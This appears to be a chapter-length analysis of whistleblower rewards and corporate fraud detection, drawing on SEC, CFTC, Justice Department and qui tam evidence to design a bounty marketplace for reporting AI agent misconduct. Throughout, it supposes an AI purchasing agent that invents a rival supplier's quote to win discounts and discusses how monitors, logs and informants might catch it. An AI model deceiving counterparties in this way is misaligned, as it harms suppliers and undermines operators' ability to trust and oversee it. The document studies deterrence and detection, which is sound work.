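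Dyck and colleagues explain this by how hard it is to find evidence. Employees come across it during ordinary work, while short sellers have to search financial reports for it. They tested the idea by identifying which of ten kinds of informant had revealed each fraud. A financial reward made a given kind 23 percentage points more likely to have revealed a fraud, a possible career benefit made it 11.5 points more likely, and a lack of inside information made it 15 points less likely. The test is not fully independent, because they classified groups as insiders based on where informants in the same cases had found their evidence.

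When larger frauds are given more weight, the effect of inside access is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A very large fraud can justify an outsider's search and make a journalist's career, which may be why the media's share nearly doubles in the weighted column. No reporter would spend weeks on the kitchen company's invented quote, worth $40,000, so its discovery depends much more on someone who already has the evidence.

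Auditors had that kind of access and still revealed only 16 frauds. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client, usually within a year, compared with about 15 percent of auditors at companies where another outsider exposed the fraud. An outside auditor whom the operator hires and can replace would also risk losing the client by reporting misconduct.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and a new auditing standard increased auditors' responsibilities. Auditors' share of third-party detections then rose from 6 to 24 percent. The same Act protected employees who reported fraud, but employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent. That fall is weak evidence that protection doesn't work, because the later period had only five employee cases and the auditors' larger share left less for everyone else. With auditors excluded, the employees' share fell only from about 20 to 17 percent.

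### Where employees could expect a reward

Employees have the best chance of a qui tam reward in industries where the government pays many of the bills. In health care, the example Dyck and colleagues used, employees revealed 7 of the 17 frauds (41 percent), compared with 19 of the 135 in other industries (14 percent), a difference that chance would rarely produce.

The comparison still rests on few cases. At the rate found elsewhere, employees would have revealed two or three of the 17 health care cases, so the excess is four or five. The researchers' list of employee cases includes qui tam suits concerning four companies, Apria Healthcare, Columbia/HCA, Olsten and Quorum, which is about enough to account for the excess. The list includes no qui tam suits for three other health care companies. At HealthSouth, the informant was a vice president who had reason to worry about legal liability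 and later received a 27-month sentence. At PhyCor, the informants were doctors who wanted better employment conditions. At Tenet, the informant remained anonymous.

Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. It is heavily regulated, and its staff may feel a stronger moral duty to report. Its companies may also have fewer layers of management, which would let more employees see what executives do. The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for regulation, layers of management and various characteristics of the fraud. But with only 17 health care cases, these adjustments may miss some differences. For instance, many clerks and nurses handle false medical bills, whereas a few people in head office can manipulate a company's accounts. On the other hand, some companies in the comparison group, such as defence contractors, also sell to the government. Their employees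 could have hoped for rewards too, which would make the measured gap too small.

The comparison also doesn't show how many of these frauds would have stayed hidden without a reward. Short sellers, the SEC, law firms, clients and competitors together revealed a third of the frauds in other industries but none in health care. Perhaps employees hoping for a reward reported the health care frauds before these other groups could find them. Earlier discovery stops the harm sooner, but that is a smaller benefit than exposing a fraud that nobody else would have found.

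The researchers looked for a flood of false accusations and found none. By their criteria, between 37 and 43 percent of health care suits were frivolous (their printed percentage and the counts beside it disagree), compared with 58 percent outside health care. But these were shareholders' suits, so the share that failed is weak evidence of how many employees' reports were false. In their summary of the article, Dyck and colleagues argued for extending rewards to corporate fraud in general. The health care result makes that proposal reasonable to try, but a marketplace cannot use it to estimate how much a bounty would increase detection.

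### The frauds nobody found

A list of exposed frauds leaves out those that stayed secret and those that companies caught early and stopped quietly. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many frauds such a list misses.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, its clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also took a harder look. The researchers counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, among 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The method needs two assumptions: that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the new scrutiny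 exposed everything they had done. The normal detection rate is then

share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught.

If 3 percent of the former clients were found to have an old fraud and only 1 percent of the others were, one fraud in three would be coming to light under normal scrutiny. The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors uncovered to 0.52 for cases in which the SEC acted. The best estimate was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. Combined with the frauds that came to light, this estimate implies that about 10 percent of large public companies were committing securities fraud in an average year.

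The first assumption, that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies, holds up fairly well. They looked no more fraudulent on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and they were not significantly more likely to get caught from 2004 to 2006. The second assumption, that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud, is almost certainly too strong, but if the scrutiny missed some frauds, the normal detection rate was even lower than one in three.

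A bounty might bring out many of the hidden two thirds of frauds if employees knew about them and kept quiet. If nobody had noticed, somebody would have to be paid to search. The Andersen episode suggests that much of the evidence was already in the companies' files, where someone with a strong reason to look could find it. A marketplace could try to copy this by making operators change auditors regularly. The effect might be weaker because an operator that expects a new auditor next year can prepare its files, while Andersen's clients had no warning.

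### Tips to employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has compiled a much larger set of cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, each the largest that a member had recently investigated. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, according to Professional Security's *Fraud red flags and losses* (2026). CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that this is almost three times the share exposed by internal audits, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, according to Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24 percent of all the frauds, and tips from customers and vendors together exposed about 14 percent. The shares were similar in ACFE's *Occupational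 Fraud 2024* (2024), in which tips exposed 43 percent of frauds and employees supplied 52 percent of the tips.

However, these are frauds against the employer, such as theft or false invoices, with a median loss of $104,000. A company wants to know if an employee is stealing from it, but an employee who reports the kitchen company's agent may cost her employer $1 million. So the survey is good evidence that colleagues and trading partners notice wrongdoing, even in cases far smaller than Enron, but poor evidence that they would report it against the company's wishes. It also covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud.

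### Who would know about an AI agent's lie

Dyck and colleagues remark that few frauds, if any, can happen without several employees knowing. An AI agent, however, can commit fraud without any employee knowing. The purchasing agent can invent a rival's quote, win the discount and close the deal on its own. The evidence is in a log, which an employee sees only if her work takes her there, perhaps as an engineer tracing a fault or a buyer wondering why the motors got cheaper. There would probably be fewer witnesses than in a human purchasing department, so the company could buy their silence for less money.

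Other parties handle the same messages as part of their normal business. The company that runs the underlying model processes every word the agent writes, and the marketplace may keep copies of the negotiations. Either could find an invented quote more easily than an outsider. But the model company earns money from the operator, much as an auditor does from a client, and half of the auditors who spoke up lost the client. The marketplace also collects fees from the operator, but it has a stronger interest in honest trade because it needs the suppliers too.

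The supplier and the rival whose offer the agent invented each hold half of the proof. Evidence from past frauds is mixed on how often such firms come forward. Clients and competitors revealed only 7 of the 152 frauds, but the main victims in those cases were shareholders. In the examiners' survey, customers and vendors supplied about a third of the tips. A supplier that has lost money has more reason to complain than most clients in the 152 frauds, but it may never suspect that the rival's offer was false.

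The nearest equivalent to a coworker may be another AI agent, such as one that checks the purchasing agent's orders or summarises its log for a manager. It would read the evidence during its ordinary work, as employees did in the fraud cases. But the operator controls what it reads and whether it can contact the marketplace.

Like short sellers, an independent monitoring firm that sees only prices and completed sales would have a good reason to look for misconduct but little evidence to examine. A larger bounty would pay for more searching, but the firm still couldn't find the invented quote, which appears only in the messages. If the marketplace gave the firm copies of those messages, under rules protecting trade secrets, a much smaller bounty might be enough.

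## How the SEC and similar programmes pay for tips

Dyck and colleagues studied frauds that surfaced before 2005, when an employee who exposed false accounts could seldom expect a reward. Congress changed that in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which directs the SEC to pay people whose information leads to a successful case. By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024).

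### From tip to payment

Suppose an accountant at a listed company notices that it has reported $20 million of sales that never took place, and she sends the SEC the false invoices through its online portal. She can earn an award only if her information is original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or her own analysis of public material. It also has to be voluntary, so she must send it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask her about the subject.

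Lawyers, accountants and market specialists sort the tips, and investigators pursue the promising ones. The accountant who sent the tip can earn money only if it leads to a case in which the SEC obtains more than $1 million in sanctions. A marketplace with the same threshold would pay nothing for a report that cost the kitchen company its whole $1 million stake.

After the final judgment, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip helped has 90 days to apply. Lawyers in the SEC's whistleblower office ask the investigators what each applicant contributed and recommend an award or a denial. Two more groups of lawyers review the recommendation before a staff committee issues a preliminary decision, which the accountant can contest. The commissioners then have 30 days to request a review. If none of them does, the decision becomes final, and an unsuccessful applicant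 can still go to a federal appeals court.

The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money the SEC collects, which may be less than it wins in court. If the company pays $8 million, the accountant receives between $800,000 and $2.4 million. If the company is bankrupt and pays nothing, the accountant receives nothing. In September 2025, for example, the SEC granted an award to someone whose help had saved investigators a lot of time, but it had collected no money to pay the award. A stake avoids this problem because the marketplace holds the money before the misconduct happens.

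Since December 2020, the SEC has presumed that an informant should get the full 30 percent if that is $5 million or less and she did nothing that would reduce it, such as taking part in the fraud. It applied the presumption in about 90 percent of cases of that size in fiscal 2024, so the accountant could reasonably expect $2.4 million. For larger awards, the SEC weighs how much each informant contributed and when. In one case, the person whose tip started the investigation received about $82 million, and a later informant received about $16 million.

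Paying the first informant more encourages people to report quickly, and the SEC also penalises delay. This partly addresses Iwasaki's worry about employees who wait to gather more evidence. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency cut eight awards that year for unreasonable delay and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

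SEC rules also forbid companies from obstructing reports, and the agency brought 11 cases over this in fiscal 2024. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million because its settlements with hundreds of clients barred them from voluntarily contacting the SEC. Seven other companies paid more than $3 million in total over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up any whistleblower award. Such clauses are a cheap alternative to bribes, because a company could remove the financial reward for every witness by adding a standard clause to every employment contract. A marketplace that offers bounties therefore needs to ban these clauses too.

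### Telling the company first

If an employee tells her own company first and reports to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day she told the company. This protects her claim to an award if someone else goes straight to the SEC in the meantime. If her company investigates and then reports itself, she can also get credit for what it discloses. In fiscal 2024 one person received more than $37 million after persistent internal complaints led the employer to investigate and report itself.

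The 120-day period protects her claim to an award but not her job. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who has told only her manager has to rely on other laws, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The rules also restrict awards for people whose job is to catch misconduct. The SEC normally pays nothing to compliance officers, internal auditors or outside accountants for what they learn at work, or to directors and executives who hear of a problem from colleagues. A bounty might otherwise tempt them to keep a problem from the company and report it to the government for the money.

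Such a person can still claim an award in three main cases: if she reasonably believes the SEC needs the information to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or its investors, if she reasonably believes the company is obstructing an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since she told her supervisor or certain senior officials, such as the company's chief lawyer. Accountants who discover misconduct during a legally required audit face stricter limits.

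These limits matter for AI agents because the person most likely to notice an invented quote may be a compliance officer who reviews the agent's log. Under SEC-style rules, she usually could not claim a bounty until 120 days after she told her supervisor. That deadline gives the company a reason to act on what its own monitoring finds. But 120 days may be too long for software, since an agent that invents one quote a week would invent 17 more in that time.

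### Reading the yearly totals

The SEC awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2023, according to *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* (Sadoudi, 2026). It awarded $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. Awards rose to $158 million for 65 people in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

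A few very large awards cause much of this variation. The $98 million that the two informants shared was almost two fifths of the 2024 total. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size* calculated that three people received nearly 90 percent of the first $88 million in 2026, while 14 others received less than $500,000 each.

The number of tips changed in a different way.

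| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The same two people account for the middle column in every year. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out* pointed out that they accounted for essentially the whole increase in tips from 2023 to 2024. But in 2025, tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, while awards fell by about three quarters.

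Awards and tips can move in opposite directions because a year's awards and tips usually come from different cases. An award in 2025 usually rewards a tip from years earlier, since the investigation, the lawsuit or settlement, the application period and the review all come first. Payment can take longer still. The SEC awarded only $60 million in fiscal 2025 but paid out $170 million, much of it for earlier awards.

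Dividing one year's awards by the same year's tips therefore gives a misleading success rate. Suppose 1,000 people send tips every year, and ten of them receive awards five years later. If the number of tips doubles this year, the apparent success rate drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, although the SEC has not yet judged the new tips. To find the true rate, the SEC would have to follow all of one year's tips until the last case closed.

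Dividing the number of tips in fiscal 2025 by the number of awards gives about 560 tips per award. This ratio is a misleading measure of an informant's chance of success, and the two heavy filers make the odds look even worse. The accountant with the false invoices has a much better chance. A marketplace that relied on the ratio would conclude that it had to offer an enormous bounty.

The SEC's decisions on award claims are no better as a guide. In fiscal 2025 it denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, so about 15 percent succeeded. But anyone can apply once the SEC posts a notice, including people whose tips the investigators never saw or never used. The SEC can permanently bar someone who makes three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five people that year.

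Insiders made up about 62 percent of the people who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024. The other 38 percent were outsiders such as investors, competitors and market observers. Ten of the 47 awards rested at least partly on the informant's own analysis. Bounties can therefore draw tips from people who don't work for the company, which is encouraging for a marketplace in reports of AI agent misconduct, because it needs informants who don't depend on the operator's monitoring.

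It is much harder to tell how many of these frauds would have come to light anyway. Of the 47 people, 27 caused the SEC to open an investigation or examination, while the other 20 contributed to an investigation that was already open. Even without the first group's tips, a short seller or a new auditor might have exposed the same frauds a year later. The SEC's figures also exclude any fraud that a manager decides against because an employee might report it.

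### Too many tips for the staff

The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of all kinds in fiscal 2025, nearly 19 percent more than the year before, according to Orrick (2026). Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026) reported that the agency's headcount fell by 17 percent that year. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reported that it lost hundreds of enforcement staff over two years.

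The SEC's whistleblower office is small, with about 30 people in September 2024, including 18 staff attorneys and four contractors. In fiscal year 2024 it received 396 applications for awards, and the SEC issued 163 final orders. The backlog may not have grown by the full difference, because one order can settle several applications, but informants still have to expect a long wait.

The SEC has also turned down many claims. It denied all 24 that it decided in the last three months of 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Smoak saw signs in the 2026 figures that the agency was becoming stingier, though it still seemed to support the programme strongly. Both sources take the whistleblowers' side, and a run of denials may just mean that the SEC decided weak claims first. In fiscal 2025 its staff made 82 preliminary recommendations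 in favour of awards, and more people received awards the next year.

Bounties paid out of penalties depend on funding for investigations, so a smaller enforcement programme could reduce future awards even if the tips improve. The SEC obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, including $235 million that defendants had already covered in other cases (SEC, 2026). The remaining $860 million compares with about $2.7 billion on a similar basis in 2025. Even if the SEC collected all $860 million and every case had an eligible informant, awards from those orders could not exceed $258 million.

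The two heavy filers show how easily a few people can clog such a system. At 20 minutes each, reading their 14,000 submissions from 2024 would have occupied more than two full-time employees for a year. The annual reports do not record how many of those tips were useful. The two people lost little more than time by sending them, because the SEC takes no deposit for reports and bars people for frivolous award claims rather than for frivolous tips.

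Two people with AI agents could send 14,000 tips in an afternoon. A deposit of $250 per report would require $3.5 million from them, which would probably stop them unless they were confident in most of their reports. A limit on reports per person would be less effective, because the owner of many AI agents could spread reports across many accounts. A marketplace could also use AI to sort the tips, but it would still need another way to confirm which ones rest on fabricated evidence.

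### Lawsuits and faster payments

The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the US government, lets an informant sue without waiting for an agency to act. She files a qui tam suit, at first in secret, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If it does and the case succeeds, she normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, she can continue alone and receive 25 to 30 percent if she wins. The Justice Department reports that settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025 and that informants filed 1,297 qui tam suits, both records. The dollar total includes cases that the government started itself.

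This right is useful when an agency has too few staff or little interest in a case, but it also lets weak cases take up courts' and defendants' time. The government still has to review each suit, which can be slow. Traders Union's *U.S. Justice Department fast-tracks benefits fraud whistleblower reviews* describes a new requirement that suits about public benefits get a first review within 60 to 120 days.

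Qui tam suits also face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one, *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, holding that a private person who sues on the government's behalf exercises executive power without a proper appointment. A federal appeals court heard arguments in the case in December 2025. A private marketplace could avoid this objection by putting its right to sue in the contract that operators sign, since its informants would not be acting for the government.

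The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, runs a programme much like the SEC's under the same 2010 law. *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reports a total that happens to match the SEC's for 2026, with an average award of more than $10 million. In November 2026 the CFTC awarded 14 people a little over $11 million between them, according to *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (Claims Journal, 2026). An employee thinking about reporting can't easily know which size of award to expect.

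The Justice Department runs its own reward programmes for tips about crimes. *DOJ Launches Its Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (Bitkower, Schrantz and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-year pilot that began in August 2024 for tips that lead to forfeitures of more than $1 million. It initially focused on crimes that other programmes did not cover, including corruption and fraud against private health insurers. By December 12, 2025, the pilot had received more than 1,000 submissions, at a rate of 30 to 60 a week, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The reward is less certain than the SEC's because the Justice Department has sole discretion over awards, while the SEC must pay at least 10 percent to an informant who qualifies.

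On October 20, the Justice Department (2026) announced what it called the first programme to pay an up-front award for tips that lead to criminal charges. Viviani (2026) reported in *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* that the programme covers certain health care offences and fraud against government programmes, and that informants will receive a sizable part of the reward much sooner.

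Early payment helps most when an informant has lost her job. If she has six months of savings, a $200,000 award in five years won't pay next year's rent, but $50,000 when prosecutors bring charges might. But charges need less proof than a conviction, so a false report that leads to charges could earn money even if it would fail at trial. A marketplace could make a similar early payment when the adjudicator finds enough evidence to open a case, pay the rest after forfeiture, and reclaim the first payment if the informant turns out to have fabricated evidence.

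### The race to report

Rewards for informants can also put pressure on the company. The Justice Department says that under its 2024 trial programme, a company that receives an internal complaint may escape charges if it reports itself within 120 days and before the department contacts it. A tip from the employee could prompt that contact at any time. Carlton Fields' *DOJ Launches Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* observed that this gives informants a reason to rush to the government and companies a reason to investigate at once.

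The October programme is likely to speed up this race. Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reported that experts had warned that pressure to report quickly could backfire on some companies. For example, a company that reports after only a week may blame the wrong employee or overlook most of the fraud.

Whether the race encourages self-detection depends on how often the company expects to win it. Under the insider bounty in the purchasing example, the company expects to forfeit $30,000 a quarter without monitoring and $47,500 with it. Suppose the company gets a 75 percent self-reporting credit whenever it reports before its employees do.

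| Share of proved cases that the company reports first | Expected forfeiture with monitoring | Most the company would pay for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| All | $11,875 | $18,125 |
| Three quarters | $20,781 | $9,219 |
| Half | $29,688 | $312 |
| A quarter | $38,594 | Nothing |

If the company expects to win the race against its employees less than about half the time, it does better by not looking for misconduct. Paying informants faster can therefore discourage the company from looking if it makes employees win too often.

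An operator may be able to investigate an AI agent faster than a company can investigate its employees. Interviewing a human purchasing department can take months, while software can search an agent's messages in minutes. A marketplace could therefore give operators days to report instead of 120, but it would still need to allow enough time to find out whether the agent told the same lie to other suppliers.

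The marketplace could also make employees more willing to tell the company first. Farella Braun + Martel's *New DOJ Corporate Whistleblower Awards Program* argues that employees are more likely to do this when they trust the company's reporting system. They also have a financial reason not to, because a self-reporting credit reduces the forfeiture and therefore the bounty. With a 20 percent bounty, an employee would get $200,000 if she went to the marketplace first and the company lost its whole $1 million stake. If she told the company and it reported itself, the forfeiture would fall to $250,000 and her share to $50,000.

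To remove that difference, the marketplace could let her keep her place in line, as the SEC does, and calculate her share before the credit. She would then receive $200,000 either way, and the marketplace could pay it from the $250,000 it still collects. The credit would have to stay below 80 percent, because with a larger one the bounty would exceed the forfeiture and make staged lies profitable.

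## Whether rewards have increased detection and reduced fraud

The SEC's counts of tips and awards don't prove that its programme deters fraud, as Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work* points out. Several researchers have therefore looked for comparison groups, such as courts where rewards stayed the same while rewards elsewhere grew.

Even a good comparison may not show how companies responded to a bounty. Suppose a marketplace introduces one, and the number of proven lies by purchasing agents falls by a fifth. The operators may have reviewed more logs and corrected their agents, or they may have shortened the logs and shown them to fewer people. Evidence from outside the company, such as the prices suppliers received, can help distinguish these explanations, but most studies of fraud lack it.

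### Larger rewards and the number of suits

The closest thing to an experiment on reward size comes from rulings by American appeals courts. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. The 94 federal district courts belong to 12 circuits, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the districts in its own circuit, so three rulings each made suits more lucrative in a single circuit. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit held that the Justice Department could influence a settlement only in a case it had joined, which let informants bargain more freely. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit allowed damages above the amount in the informant's first complaint, and in 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the damages.

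After such a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits than the trend in other circuits would predict. The average court received 2.88 suits a year, so the increase was about one extra suit per court every five years. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled by 3 percent. If the extra money had mostly attracted weak claims, both shares should have fallen.

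Informants can often choose where to sue, so some might just have moved their suits to courts where rewards were higher. Dey and colleagues checked for this and found no drop in suits elsewhere. They also found smaller changes in the suits that the department brought itself, which suggests that the department had not simply become more active in those circuits.

Other problems are harder to dismiss. The study relies on only three rulings, so anything else that happened in those circuits at the time could distort the results. The 1994 ruling also makes settlements a poorer measure of quality, because it let a company pay an informant more in exchange for a broad release from liability, without the government's approval. Longer investigations may be a sign of better evidence, as Dey and colleagues believe, but a department with more suits and the same staff would also take longer over each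 one. They measured the effect of a ruling rather than of an extra dollar, so a marketplace cannot use their results to choose between a 10 and a 20 percent bounty. With those reservations, the study is good evidence that larger rewards bring in somewhat more reports without lowering their quality.

According to the complaints, 897 employees had first raised the problem at work. Of these, 60 percent said the company ignored it, 10 percent said the company tried to cover it up, and only 6 percent reported an internal investigation. These are the employees' accounts, and a company that fixed the problem would probably never have been sued.

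### What reporting cost the informants

More than a third of those employees said the company had fired them, and only a fifth described no retaliation. Their later careers went better than this suggests. Dey and colleagues found 89 informants on a professional networking site. They had a new job after 1.1 years on average. It was as good as the old one or better in 52 percent of cases and worse in 10 percent, and 21 percent of the informants became self-employed.

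The researchers also used public records to compare a larger group of up to 1,168 informants with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The informants' income was 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower one, five and ten years after the suit, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This measure is crude because it uses the median income of each person's neighbourhood, so it would show no loss for an informant who lost her job but kept her house.

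At $6,500 a year, ten years of lower income would cost $65,000. Going 1.1 years without pay would add roughly $56,000, based on the median listed-company employee's pay of about $50,600 a year. The total of about $120,000 is not far below the $150,000 that the kitchen company's employee expected to lose. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000, multiplying an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share.

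On these averages, an informant roughly breaks even or gains a little, but few informants get close to the average. About four in five receive nothing, and those who win wait four years on average. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, obtained government records of almost 6,000 suits and found that the mean payment to informants in successful health care cases was $3.8 million, but the median was about $250,000. An employee with a mortgage might reasonably refuse such a gamble even if it pays on average. A marketplace might persuade more employees to report by covering lost wages after any honest report than by raising the bounty.

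### Cases with an informant and cases without

Informants may also make it easier to punish frauds that the authorities already know about. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, combined government records of employees' allegations with the full set of US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation. Where an employee had come forward, penalties were higher, guilty executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner. ASU Now's *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports that in these cases fines against the company were also 8.5 percent more likely, and criminal sanctions against employees were 6.6 percent more likely.

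However, the cases with informants may have been different from the start. Employees may speak up more often about the worst frauds, or when they hold documents that would have persuaded any court. Call and colleagues also studied allegations rather than rewards, and only in cases that regulators pursued. Their results therefore fit the idea that an informant raises the chance of proof, but they cannot show how many frauds would otherwise have stayed hidden, or whether money brought the informants forward.

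### Medicare's bills after a suit

Leder-Luis used payment records from 1999 to 2016 to estimate how much Medicare fraud stopped after informants sued. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and disabled people. He grouped successful suits by the kind of billing they challenged and analyzed the four largest groups he could trace in the records.

For each group he built a comparison from spending that no informant had challenged, mostly on other kinds of care where spending had once risen in the same way. If the rise came in a different year, he shifted the series in time to line it up. He then weighted these series so that together they matched the suspect spending before the first suit. He estimated what the suits saved as the gap between actual spending and the comparison over the next five years, discounted at 10 percent a year.

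| Billing practice | Settlements | Estimated saving over five years | Saving per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated "outlier" payments to hospitals | $923 million | $17.46 billion | $18.92 |
| Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Needless overnight stays for a spinal procedure | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
| Other needless hospital admissions | $172 million | $1.22 billion | $7.09 |

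The savings come to $18.9 billion on $1.9 billion of settlements, but more than nine tenths of the savings come from outlier payments, which are extra payments for unusually expensive patients. Medicare estimated a patient's cost from the hospital's current charges and its past ratio of costs to charges, so a hospital that raised its charges quickly seemed to be treating very expensive patients.

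People outside the company had already noticed this practice at the hospital chain Tenet before the first suit over it, which dates from November 4, 2002. According to an SEC complaint, an analyst at the investment bank UBS Warburg exposed the scheme in a report that October, and Tenet's share price immediately fell by about 14 percent. California Healthline's *HHS Office of Inspector General Will Audit Medicare Outlier Payments* traced a federal audit to concerns that an insurance company raised in mid-October. In January 2003, Tenet said it would cut its outlier payments from $65 million a month to $8 million because it expected new Medicare rules (California Healthline, *Tenet To Voluntarily Reduce Medicare Outlier Payments by $700 Million Per Year*). CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued those rules in June and closed the loophole from August (CMS 2003).

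Qui tam suits begin in secret, so other hospitals were very unlikely to be reacting to this one in its first months. The suit may have helped persuade the government to act, and the later settlements may have discouraged new schemes. But the analyst's report and the new formula could explain much of the fall without the suit.

The estimate also depends on how fast the payments would have kept growing. CMS put the overpayments at just over $2 billion in 2002. Five more years at that level would have cost about $10 billion, less than the estimated $17.46 billion. When Leder-Luis assumed that spending in all four cases would have stayed flat, his total fell from $18.9 billion to $5.56 billion.

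The three cases other than outlier payments saved about $1.5 billion on $987 million of settlements. Botox is unusual because US regulators approved it for migraine about two months after its maker settled claims of promoting it for headaches, so there was little future misuse to prevent. The other two cases saved nearly four dollars for every dollar of settlement.

These were among the largest successful cases, and almost two thirds of health care suits recover nothing, so the typical suit surely saves less. But the litigation also costs the government little. Leder-Luis put federal spending on health care qui tam suits at no more than $108.5 million in 2018, and the saving from fewer needless admissions alone would cover about eleven years of that. He did not estimate what would happen without the law. He also noted that automated audits of Medicare data might achieve some of the same results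 without paying informants 15 to 30 percent of the recovery.

His evidence is better than most for telling a real drop in fraud from better concealment, because he measured what Medicare paid, and a hospital cannot reduce that by destroying documents. A hospital could switch to another kind of overbilling, which he partly accounted for. In the spinal cases, spending on overnight stays fell by $539 million but spending on outpatient procedures rose by $258 million, so he counted only the difference. He could not check whether hospitals had switched to unrelated frauds.

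A marketplace could copy this approach by watching prices. If the kitchen company's discounts shrink after a bounty begins, its agent is probably inventing fewer quotes.

Leder-Luis also points out a flaw in paying informants a share of past damage. A small fraud that would continue for years may do great harm in total, but early on an informant's share would be too small to make suing worthwhile. A fixed stake avoids this problem because the bounty for the first invented quote can be as large as for the fiftieth.

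### Company accounts after a reward law

Researchers who study accounting fraud have no equivalent of Medicare's payment records. They also lack an obvious comparison group, because the Dodd-Frank Act introduced rewards for tips about all listed US companies at about the same time.

Berger and Lee, in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), found that state laws were already a partial substitute for the SEC's whistleblower programme when it began in 2011. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, false accounts could count as fraud against the state, and an informant could claim a reward. The SEC's programme was therefore a bigger change for companies without such shareholders.

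They measured fraud with the F-score, a formula that estimates from a company's published accounts how likely it is that somebody has manipulated them. Among the newly exposed companies, the estimated probability fell by 12 to 22 percent relative to companies that already faced a state law. It also fell by 11.5 percent when companies first came under a state law, and by more where informants stood to earn more. Lee's earlier dissertation estimated the effect of the state laws at 7 percent, so the size depends on the method. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018) describes separate research by Wiedman and Zhu that also found a deterrent effect.

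The link with the size of the reward supports a causal interpretation, since few other explanations would account for it. The main threat to this interpretation is that the companies these pension funds invest in may differ from other companies. They may have recovered differently from the 2008 financial crisis or responded differently to other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act.

Berger and Lee combined the middle of their range, 17 percent, with an early estimate by Dyck and colleagues that 11.2 percent of large listed companies commit fraud. They concluded that the rewards prevent fraud at about 1.9 percent of such companies. This relies on the strong assumption that a 17 percent lower score means 17 percent less fraud. A manager who stops inflating sales lowers the score, but so might one who learns to inflate them in a way the formula doesn't detect.

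They suggest that worried managers tightened internal controls to find fraud before an informant reported it. If so, the managers took up the self-detection that a stake can discourage, which would be the most encouraging result in this literature for a marketplace. But tighter controls are their explanation for the lower scores, and the scores cannot confirm it.

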